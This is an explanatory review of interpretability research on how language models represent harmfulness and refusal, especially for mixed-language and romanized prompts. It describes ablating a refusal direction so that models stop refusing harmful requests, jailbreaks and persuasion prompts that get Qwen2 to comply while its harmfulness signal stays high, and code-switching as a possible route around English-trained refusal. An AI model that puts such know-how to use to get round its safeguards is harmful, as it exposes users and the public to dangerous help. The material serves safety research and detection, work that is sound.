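# How language models represent harmful intent in mixed-language prompts

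## Mixed-language prompts and how a model's activations are read

A mixed-language prompt is a request to a language model that contains more than one language or script. Bilingual people write to each other this way every day, and to chatbots too. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful help, but much of that training is in English, and refusals are less reliable in many other languages. It is not obvious whether a model judges a request by its meaning when half of it is in English and half is in another language.

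When a model answers a harmful mixed-language request, it may have failed to represent the harmful intent, or it may have represented it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing the reply. This requires access to the model's parameters, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish them. Most of the evidence also comes from prompts in a single language. The two results that later experiments rely on most come from English prompts and may not hold for mixed-language ones.

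### What mixing does to a sentence

Code-switching, which some authors call code-mixing, is alternating between languages within a text or a sentence. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*: "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" The Korean words are the title of *Pride and Prejudice*.

English supplies the word order here, so it is the grammatical frame of the sentence, and the Korean title only fills a slot in it. Park and colleagues also reverse the example, asking "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" This sentence has a Korean frame, with the verb at the end and a Korean particle marking the English title as the object. A bilingual reader understands the two versions as the same question. *Lost in the Mix* (2025), a study of how well models understand code-switched text, traces the idea of a frame to a linguistic theory, Myers-Scotton's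 Matrix Language Frame model of 1993, in which one language provides the grammar of the clause and the other contributes content without changing that grammar.

The script can also change. Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, as many people do on a phone keyboard. "Who wrote Omangwa Pyeongyeon?" contains the same Korean title as before and sounds the same when read aloud, but it is a rather different input for a model.

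### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, while a Korean word may take several. The romanized spelling of the Korean word splits into different tokens, many of which also appear in unrelated words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often thirty or more.

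Practically all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes updates and adds them on. The attention part of the layer goes first and brings in information from earlier tokens; the MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token by itself. If x is the vector that enters a layer, a the attention update and m the MLP update, then what leaves the layer is

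x + a + m

The model builds the vector by addition, so a researcher can read the vector's state at any layer. These readings are the activations.

Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the model can't use the rest of the sentence when it processes "Who" in the example, but it can use the whole sentence by the question mark. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on the whole request, so the end is the natural place to check whether the model represents it as harmful. In a code-switched prompt, the end is also the only place where both languages are sure to be available.

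Chat software wraps the user's request in a template, which adds a few marker tokens after the request to signal the start of the model's turn. "The end" can therefore mean either the last token of the request or the last token of the template.

### Directions, probes and interventions

Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in activation space: the further an activation lies along a certain line, the more of the property the text has. The usual way to find such a line is the difference in means. A researcher takes a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, picks a layer and a token position, and averages the activations in each set:

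r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The projection of an activation x on u is the dot product x · u, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This number is the prompt's score. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

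A probe is a more flexible instrument. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use the standard form to test for harmfulness:

y = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the vector under test (in this case an attention or MLP update), w and b are the weights and offset learned in training, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on prompts outside its training set, simple arithmetic can extract the information from v, but the model itself may not use it.

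AUROC is the usual measure of how well a probe or projection works. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on how the prompts are ranked, so it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

The silhouette score measures something else, namely how tightly prompts cluster. For each prompt, one takes the average distance to the other members of its own group (call it "in") and the average distance to the nearest other group ("out"), and computes

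(out − in) / max(in, out)

If a point's average distance is 2 to the rest of its own group and 8 to the other group, its silhouette score is (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. Scores run from −1 to 1, and those above 0.7 usually count as strong clustering, but they are hard to reach in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two groups of prompts can have a modest silhouette score and still have a near-perfect AUROC along one well-chosen line.

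All of this is observation. To find out whether a direction matters to the model's behaviour, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

Addition pushes the activation along the direction, with a strength α that the researcher chooses:

x′ = x + α u

If behaviour changes when a direction goes away or gets stronger, the direction has some causal role, though exactly what role can remain open.

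### One direction that switches refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations at every layer, at the template tokens after the instruction. They then tested these candidate directions on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the most effective one.

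In the causal tests, ablating the chosen direction at every layer and every token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at just one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Ablation was fairly specific to refusal, since it had little effect on general benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

Later work finds that refusal has more than one dimension, so describing it as a single direction is too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, although adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused. One direction is still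 a good approximation for many purposes, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that it carries over between languages in which a model reliably refuses.

A harder problem is determining what the direction represents. In the recipe, the model is about to refuse the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones, so the difference in means picks up both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this, naming the direction for what it does and allowing that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". This ambiguity is serious for mixed-language prompts, because a low score could mean that the model did not detect the harm, or that it detected the harm but did not refuse.

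### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires prompts where one occurs without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore collected four groups of instructions: harmful ones that the model correctly refused, harmless ones it correctly accepted, harmful ones it mistakenly accepted, and harmless ones it mistakenly refused. All were plain requests with no jailbreak wording.

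They read the activations at both positions described above, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. They did this because they had earlier observed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the closing template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the request is complete.

Zhao and colleagues used the two groups that the model handled correctly, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, as reference clusters and tested which cluster the mistakes fell closer to. Their project page shows that at the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. The clusters at this position therefore follow harmfulness, regardless of how the model responded. At the last template token the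 pattern reverses, and the clusters follow whether the model refused. When Zhao and colleagues checked neighbouring positions, only the last instruction token showed the pattern expected of harmfulness.

The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. Slides by Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so observing refusals is not enough to show that the two directions do different things.

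Zhao and colleagues devised the reply inversion task, in which the prompt describes a request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word of agreement therefore signals harm, and a word of refusal signals harmlessness. When the request came from a user who wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, where the normal answer is "Certainly", either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

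The answer about the cake could stay "No" either because the model's judgement didn't change or because the refusal direction simply pushes towards the word "No". The harmful request is more informative because these explanations predict different answers. A direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly", but the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". It therefore seems to act close to the output, on the vocabulary of refusal. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum, asked whether a "No" in this task is a refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the "refusal rate" in the test is just the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. That weakens any claim that the direction represents a decision to decline, but the contrast with the harmfulness direction still holds.

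How cleanly the harmfulness and refusal directions separate depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, reproduced the two directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they found the directions close together around layer 12 and well apart only in the late layers. A "harmfulness" score from a middle layer may therefore contain a fair amount of refusal. Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a single average direction could miss some kinds of harm. Both findings make a low score on a mixed-language prompt harder to interpret.

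Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its harmfulness signal. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests using only the harmfulness clusters. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta trained specifically to detect unsafe content. In most of those cases, Qwen2's activations contained the information needed to identify the request as harmful, even though the model complied.

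Models may fail to use the information they hold about harmfulness partly because they learn to detect harm and to refuse at different stages of training. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models, trained only to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which had learned to follow instructions and to refuse. Their probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically raise the AUROC. To measure refusal, they used a method related to the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activation into words, and recorded how far each update shifted the model towards refusal words. For MLP updates, the extra shift on harmful prompts grew after post-training in all 18 pairs. It also moved towards the output, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23% of the positive shift before post-training and 64% after.

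Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached a similar view of refusal from the geometry of one model, OLMo-3. The contrast of prompts that yields the refusal direction in the finished model also yields a direction in the base model, but the cosine between the two is only 0.155. This is above the roughly 0.01 expected for unrelated directions but far from a match. Post-training appears to create most of the refusal direction.

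Neither comparison was about language, but they give a reason to expect trouble with mixed-language prompts. If a model learns what is harmful from pretraining text in many languages, and learns to refuse in a later stage of training with far more English, it might recognize that a mixed-language prompt is harmful but fail to refuse it. Experiments would have to show whether this happens.

### An invented example, and three ways to fail

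A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the measurements can disagree. Suppose activations have two entries instead of thousands, the direction u is (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses whenever the score x · u is at least 5. A real model's chance of refusing rises more gradually, but this simplification doesn't affect the comparison.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
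| Harmful, in English | (5, 5) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 | refuses |
| Same request, mixed-language | (3, 2) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 | answers |
| Harmless | (1, 1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 | answers |

The mixed prompt scores higher than the harmless one, so the model represents some difference between them. But the mixed prompt still scores well below 5, and the model answers it. If a hundred harmful mixed prompts all scored about 3.4 and a hundred harmless ones all scored about 1.4, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, yet the model would comply with every harmful request. A high AUROC on mixed prompts is therefore rather poor evidence that the model is safe, even though it is good evidence that harm is detectable.

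When a model does answer a harmful mixed prompt, there are three possible explanations, and they leave different traces.

The model may not represent the harm in a mixed-language prompt. In the example, the mixed prompt might then sit at (1.2, 0.9) and score 1.44, almost the same as the harmless prompt, and the AUROC over many prompts would be near 0.5. But these results wouldn't prove the harm is absent, because a direction computed from English prompts could miss harm that the model represents along a different direction when languages mix. A researcher would at least have to train a new probe on mixed prompts and find that it also fails, and even then a more complex classifier might succeed.

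The harm may be represented too weakly, as it is in the table. The mixed prompt needs a push of 1.6 along u before the model refuses, while the harmless prompt needs 3.6. A large enough push makes a model refuse anything, so restoring refusal this way proves little unless we also compare the sizes of the pushes.

Alternatively, the model may represent the harm but not act on it. Detecting this requires separate scores for harmfulness and refusal. For example, the mixed prompt might score 7 on the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, the same as the English version, but only 2 on the refusal direction at the last token of the template. Training such a model to understand mixed sentences better would not help much, because it already represents the request as harmful but does not connect that to refusal.

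## Do the middle layers work in English? Evidence from the logit lens

According to a popular account, multilingual models translate their input into English, process it in English, and translate the answer back. If this were right, the middle layers would represent a request half in Korean as an English one, and safety training in English would apply to it.

The evidence for this account comes mostly from a technique called the logit lens, which researchers have applied to text in one language and to short lists of word translations. The lists label the two languages and place them side by side, so they are very different from a code-switched sentence. The experiments did not involve harmful requests either, so applying their results to harmful mixed-language prompts means extrapolating from easier material.

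### Decoding a layer into words

To choose its next token, a model compares the vector that leaves the last layer with every token in its vocabulary. An output matrix U holds one row for each token, and each row is as long as the activation. The dot product of the activation with a row is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token t) = exp(U_t · x) / (sum of exp(U_s · x) over all tokens s)

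Here x is the activation after the model's usual rescaling, and U_t is the row for token t. A model normally applies this formula only after the last layer. But the residual stream has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also apply the formula to the activation from an earlier layer, such as layer 20. The result is roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. This method is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020.

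Each row of U is a direction, so the lens projects an activation onto tens of thousands of directions, one for each token the model can output.

### Llama-2's detour through English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belongs to one language, unlike "an", which occurs in English, French and German. Their translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. The repetition task has the same layout but asks the model to repeat the word. The cloze task asks for a word that fits a description, such as a thing that people give as a gift and find in gardens.

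The Chinese test used 139 words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. This made it possible to measure, at each layer, the probabilities of both a Chinese word, such as "花", and its translation, "flower", at the last token of the prompt. The two need not add up to 1, since other tokens can have some probability.

On the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly and became the higher of the two in the last few layers. The pattern was the same for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 80 layers, the English word was more probable from about layer 41 to layer 70, even though the French-to-Chinese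 prompts contained no English.

The results of the repetition task were less clear, because the probability of the Chinese answer rose together with that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization plays a part. All of their Chinese answers were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seemed weaker when the model had a single token for the word.

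The effect also appears in running text, not just word lists. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3 on the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token.

### Translation or shared concepts

There are at least two ways to read this result. On the translation reading, the model converts the input to English words and works with those. On the concept reading, it represents the idea of a flower in a form that belongs to no language, and the lens decodes this as "flower" only because the English token is closest to that representation.

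A toy calculation, based on a sketch by Wendler and colleagues but with invented numbers, shows why the lens can't easily separate the two. Suppose activations have three entries: the language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the amount of "flower" in the meaning, and everything the vocabulary ignores. Let the token "flower" be (−1, 2, 0) and "花" be (1, 1, 0). The English token has the larger meaning entry because the model has seen far more English. If these are the only two tokens, the lens gives:

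| Layer | Activation | Logit of "flower" | Logit of "花" | Lens result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (0, 3, 10) | 0 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3 | 95% "flower" |
| Last | (3, 3, 0) | 3 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 3 | 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 | 95% "花" |

In the middle layer the language entry is exactly zero, so the activation is neither English nor Chinese. The lens still gives 95% English.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the concept reading. They measured how strongly activations point towards the token vectors, relative to how strongly those vectors point towards each other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this figure stayed around 20% through the middle layers, while English was leading, and rose to 30% only near the end, when Chinese took over. If the model had finished an English translation at layer 50 and then started again from there, the figure should have jumped around that point.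 Most of the middle-layer activation therefore seems to represent something other than a candidate next word. They conclude that the model works with concepts that lean towards English, which makes English a pivot in meaning but not in vocabulary.

### Steering and swapping activations

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred view. They had each of four larger models write 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens beforehand. In Mandarin, it had for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four, and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Other researchers have tested models from the same family as Aya-23-35B on code-mixed input.

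Whether a word appeared in English first depended on the kind of word. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. Across the full set, nouns and verbs often went through English, while in Llama and Aya prepositions and determiners seldom did. This is some evidence against the idea that the models literally translate from English, since translating whole sentences would require the prepositions and determiners too. It roughly fits the idea that only words that express a concept pass through a shared space that leans toward English.

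Schut and colleagues rely more on their steering experiment. To make a model write about a topic, such as animals, in a given language, they computed a direction for that topic and added it to the model's activations. Directions computed from English text worked better than those from text in the language the model was writing in. They infer that the model's representation space is not universal, because in a universal space the language of the source text shouldn't matter.

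That inference seems too quick, because these models were trained on much more English than any other language, and an English direction may just be a less noisy estimate of a concept that all the languages share. Their own comparison fits this explanation fairly well, since directions for the same topic in different languages had relatively high cosine similarity, with a remainder specific to each language. Wu and colleagues got a different result from a similar test. They steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-3 with the difference between "good" and "bad", and the English pair worked about as well as the pair in the text's own language. However, testing one pair of sentiment words is cruder than testing dozens of topics.

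Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another run and records how the output changes. In one run, Llama 2 7B translated "book" from German to Italian. In the other it translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token from the book run into the lemon run, at one layer at a time:

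| Layer of the copy | Output of the lemon run |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the copy |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language therefore enters the vector before the concept does, and a researcher can change the language while leaving the concept alone.

Their second experiment tested whether each language has its own version of a concept. Suppose an activation is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l. The average over five languages is then

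c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a muddle that the model could not use. Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. They found the same in several other models, including Qwen1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

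This is good evidence against separate concepts for separate languages, at least for simple words. It is weaker evidence against an English pivot, because the average would have worked just as well if the model had converted all five words to the same English form. Distinguishing a shared concept from an English pivot requires models that are less likely to favour English.

### Models with other training mixes

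*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) ran the word tasks on two models trained on large amounts of Japanese text. Wu and colleagues included a Chinese-dominant model and a balanced multilingual one, and *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5.

| Model | Training text | What the lens decodes in the middle layers | Source |
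|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English | English | Wendler and colleagues |
| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training, 90% of it Japanese | a mixture of English and Japanese | Zhong and colleagues |
| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | Japanese for Japanese and Chinese, English for French | Zhong and colleagues |
| Baichuan-2 | mostly Chinese | Chinese, even for English text | Wu and colleagues |
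| BLOOM | many languages, fairly balanced | no clear language | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5 | large shares of English and Chinese | no English | Zhang and colleagues |

The language in the middle layers seems to be whichever is most common in the training data, which for most models is English. The Qwen1.5 entry has the weakest evidence, a single remark without figures.

BLOOM provides the best evidence that a model can share meaning across languages without the shared form resembling words in any of them. Its middle layers mostly decode to symbols with no obvious meaning. But when Wu and colleagues compared its activations for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, they found that translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, as in the other models. A researcher using only the lens could miss this common representation. Qwen1.5 may be another example, based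 on the remark by Zhang and colleagues and the averaging result of Dumas and colleagues together, though the two groups used different sizes of the model.

Comparing finished models is an imperfect test because they differ in much besides language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a cleaner test, in which researchers retrained models with different ratios of English to other languages. Representations shared across languages formed even without English and without any dominant language. Changing a small set of features in the final layers was enough to change the output language. On this evidence, sharing comes from how these models learn in general, and the dominance of English affects what the shared space looks like.

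Anthropic studied one of its own closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with circuit tracing. This method breaks activations down into features, components that each respond to something recognizable, and follows how features activate one another as the model produces an answer. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports features that English, French and Chinese share. Willison (2025), in a blog note of the same title, highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages runs through similar circuits. This also supports shared concepts, again for prompts in one language at a time.

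The lean towards a dominant language can still affect content. Zhong and colleagues asked, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year begins. Llama-2 correctly answered April, but its middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. LLM-jp's middle layers did not show this pattern. This is one question from a small set and is unrelated to safety, but it suggests that a shared space need not be culturally neutral. Ideas about what is harmful could also lean towards the dominant language's culture.

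### English and Latin script as defaults for the output

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that some of the English in the middle layers is unrelated to the meaning of the text, contrary to what both readings so far assume.

Researchers looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. Then they repeated this with an activation from the good run of an unrelated passage. If the unrelated activation improves the translation just as much, the improvement can't come from copying the passage's content.

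For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, this gives three stages:

- Around layer 16, copying from a run that translates into English switches the output to English, in 68% to 94% of cases depending on the language pair. The unrelated passage does this equally well. On chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, both kinds of copy go from about 8 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16.
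- At layer 17 the content starts to matter. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying from the matching passage raises accuracy from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17. The unrelated passage only reaches 26%, which is about chance.
- Most other target languages, such as Russian or Chinese, only become settled around layers 22 to 24.

Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B go through the stages in the same order but at different depths, and the steps are more gradual in Llama.

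The English signal appears before the content and is nearly the same whatever the passage says. It behaves like a default setting for the language of the reply. Qian and Scherrer checked this with the logit lens on translations from English into Norwegian Nynorsk. The probability of English function words, such as articles, rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For translations into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% until layer 23, then rose quickly. The source text was English in both cases, which may have strengthened the effect.

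They describe the default as English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. That would also explain why Dumas and colleagues could switch Llama 2 to Italian as early as layer 12. But a copy at one token position shows what information is available there, and the model may have computed it elsewhere.

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found a similar default for script alone when they asked models to respell words from one script in another. When Llama-2-13B respelled the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the lens showed the Latin-letter pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appeared. Romanized pieces appeared in the last ten layers of all five models they tested, whether the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic or Greek.

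"Kaduva" is not an English word, so the model can't have been translating into English here. It seems to use Latin spelling as an intermediate step between scripts. But respelling depends on sound, and earlier work found romanized forms less often in translation, repetition and cloze tasks.

Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that control the script of its replies by patching individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching five heads was enough to change the script. When the model answered romanized Hindi prompts with these heads' activity copied in from the Devanagari versions throughout the reply, all 70 replies came out in Devanagari. The opposite switch succeeded in 77% of cases. Turning off the ten strongest heads made 20% of Devanagari replies revert to Latin script but changed no Latin replies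 to Devanagari. Latin script appears to be the model's default.

These heads control the script a model writes. How well it reads a romanized request is a separate question.

### What the lens leaves out of a mixed prompt

The logit lens shows which words a model is preparing to output, but for a harmful mixed-language prompt, we want to know how the model represents the request.

Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal at two different token positions. At the last token of the chat template, the next word is the first word of the reply, so the lens might show "Sorry" or "Sure". This is evidence about refusal, and perhaps about the language of the reply. The harmfulness signal is clearest at the last token of the request, where the next token is just a marker from the template. The lens therefore need not show a word like "dangerous" there, even if the model represents the danger.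 Wendler and colleagues make the general point that anything an activation contains besides the upcoming output enters the lens only as noise.

A model may recognize harm even if the logit lens shows no English safety words in its middle layers. BLOOM's middle layers, for example, hold shared meaning that the lens doesn't turn into words of any language. When English words do appear, they aren't enough to show that the model understood the prompt, because some of the English comes from a default that is in place before the content. The English safety words that researchers have seen inside Sarvam-30B, a model for Indian languages, therefore need support from other measurements.

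For mixed prompts, it may not matter much whether the translation reading or the concept reading is right. On either reading, if the early layers interpret a code-switched request correctly, the middle layers should represent about the same thing as for the English version, and harm should be as visible there. But the early layers may get it wrong, for example when the tokenizer splits a romanized word into pieces that also belong to unrelated words. Wendler and colleagues believe that Llama-2 joins tokens into words and words into larger units in these early layers. However, in the first half of the model the lens gives nearly the same probability to every token in the vocabulary, so it reveals almost nothing about the stage where mixing languages is most likely to cause errors.

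## Where a code-switched sentence sits between its two languages

A request that is half English and half Korean could have activations close to those of the English version, the Korean version, or neither. This may matter for safety because if mixing languages moves a harmful request away from its English version, a model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples might not refuse it.

The experiments on this question use trivia, translated sentences and social media posts, and none measures harmful intent. This makes the effect of mixing easier to isolate, because most of the content gives a model no reason to refuse.

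### Four versions of one question

Park and colleagues used sets of four versions of the same factual question. One version is in English, one is in another language, and two mix the languages, one with an English frame and one with the other language's frame. They paired English with Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean, Marathi, Spanish, Toba Batak and Urdu, with 80 questions per language for each frame.

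The mixed versions come from CodeMixQA, a benchmark that Winata, Anugraha and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026). They prompted a language model to mix a second language into difficult English trivia questions while keeping the grammar of one of the two languages. Native speakers found the questions more natural when the grammar was not English, so those versions are probably closer to what bilingual people write.

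To locate a mixed question, Park and colleagues averaged the activations of all its tokens at a given layer and did the same for the two single-language versions. If s is the cosine similarity between two such averages, the Anchor Bias of the mixed question is

AB = s(English, mixed) − s(other language, mixed)

A positive value means that the mixed question is closer to the English version.

Raw cosines are hard to compare across models, because even unrelated questions have very similar activations. Their average similarity is 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B and 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Park and colleagues therefore measured the average similarity μ of unrelated English questions at each layer and rescaled:

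s′ = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

Unrelated questions now score about 0 and identical ones score 1. If a mixed question has a cosine of 0.96 with the English version and 0.94 with the Korean one, and μ is 0.90, the rescaled similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the Anchor Bias is +0.2 instead of +0.02. The μ in the numerator cancels out in the subtraction, so the correction magnifies differences without changing their sign. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it magnifies them by a factor of almost 50. The final score is an average over the upper half of the layers.

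Across ten models, the mean Anchor Bias was +0.246 with an English frame and −0.320 with the other language's frame, with the same signs in every model. The models also answered less accurately than they did in English. Their average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14.8 in English and fell by 3.5 points with an English frame and 6.2 points with the other frame.

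Bias and accuracy loss had a correlation of 0.485 across models and frames, which is some evidence that models answer badly because the question has moved away from English. But the models did even worse on questions entirely in the other language, with an average of 6.7, so a question that sits near that version could get a poor answer simply because the model is weaker in that language. Only three Qwen models did worse on the mixed question with a non-English frame than on the same question in the other language alone, which suggests that mixing itself lowered their accuracy.

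Another version of the questions, in which English words switch at random, had a bias of −0.026 but still lost 5.2 points, so position between the two languages can't explain the whole loss. How much the frame affects accuracy also seems to depend on the models and languages. Winata and colleagues tested eleven models on a wider set of languages, and average F1 fell from 16.9 to 14.9 with an English frame and to 14.4 with the other frame, a difference of only half a point.

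### Grammar, vocabulary and token counts

The two mixed versions differ in their share of English tokens as well as in grammar. On average, 59% of the tokens are English when the frame is English, and 40% when it is not. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions with a more even balance. The table shows the gap in Anchor Bias between the two frames, calculated question by question, which gives larger numbers than the averages above.

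| Share of English tokens | Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.30 | 1.74 |
| 35% to 65% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 45% to 55% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The gap was still statistically significant in the narrowest range, but it was about 70% smaller. Much of the apparent effect of grammar comes from how many words each language supplies.

A second control separates word order from vocabulary. Park and colleagues took the questions that pair English with Korean, put English words in Korean order and Korean words in English order, and measured the bias in three small models. A bias of +1 corresponds to pure English and −1 to pure Korean.

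| Input | Mean Anchor Bias |
|---|---|
| English | +1.000 |
| English words in Korean order | +0.647 |
| Mixed, English frame | +0.140 |
| Mixed, Korean frame | −0.625 |
| Korean words in English order | −0.876 |
| Korean | −1.000 |

A sentence made of English words stays on the English side even in Korean word order, and one made of Korean words stays on the Korean side. Word order changes how far to that side the sentence sits. Some of this change may come from the sentence becoming ungrammatical when its words are scrambled, rather than from Korean grammar.

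The sign is less stable than the averages suggest. With either frame, Hindi and Toba Batak questions were on the English side, while Bengali, Korean and Marathi questions were on the other side. In a separate check of the measure, English-framed questions came out negative for four Llama and Mistral models, including two that had been positive in the main results. The relative result is more reliable than the sign, because the version with an English frame was closer to English than the version without one in all nine languages.

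When Park and colleagues replaced English with Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese, activations in Aya-Expanse-8B still shifted with the frame, though less so for every language except Spanish. The shift therefore does not depend on English being the model's pivot language, if the model has one.

They also compared 49 Hindi-English questions in Devanagari with romanized versions. Romanization widened the gap between the frames from 1.08 to 3.74, mainly because the Hindi-framed questions moved further towards Hindi, although one might expect Latin letters to bring them closer to English. This small test in one model suggests that romanizing a question changes how the model represents it.

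### What the late layers may be measuring

The gap between the two frames is small in the early layers and largest in the last 30%. In those late layers, the model is predicting the next token at each position, and Anchor Bias averages over every token of the question. Because the next token in a Korean-framed question is often Korean, some of the lean towards Korean could reflect the words the model predicts rather than how it represents the question's meaning.

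The averaging also limits the measure's usefulness for studying harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal was clearest at the last token of the request. An average over all tokens could change while the activation at that token stayed much the same.

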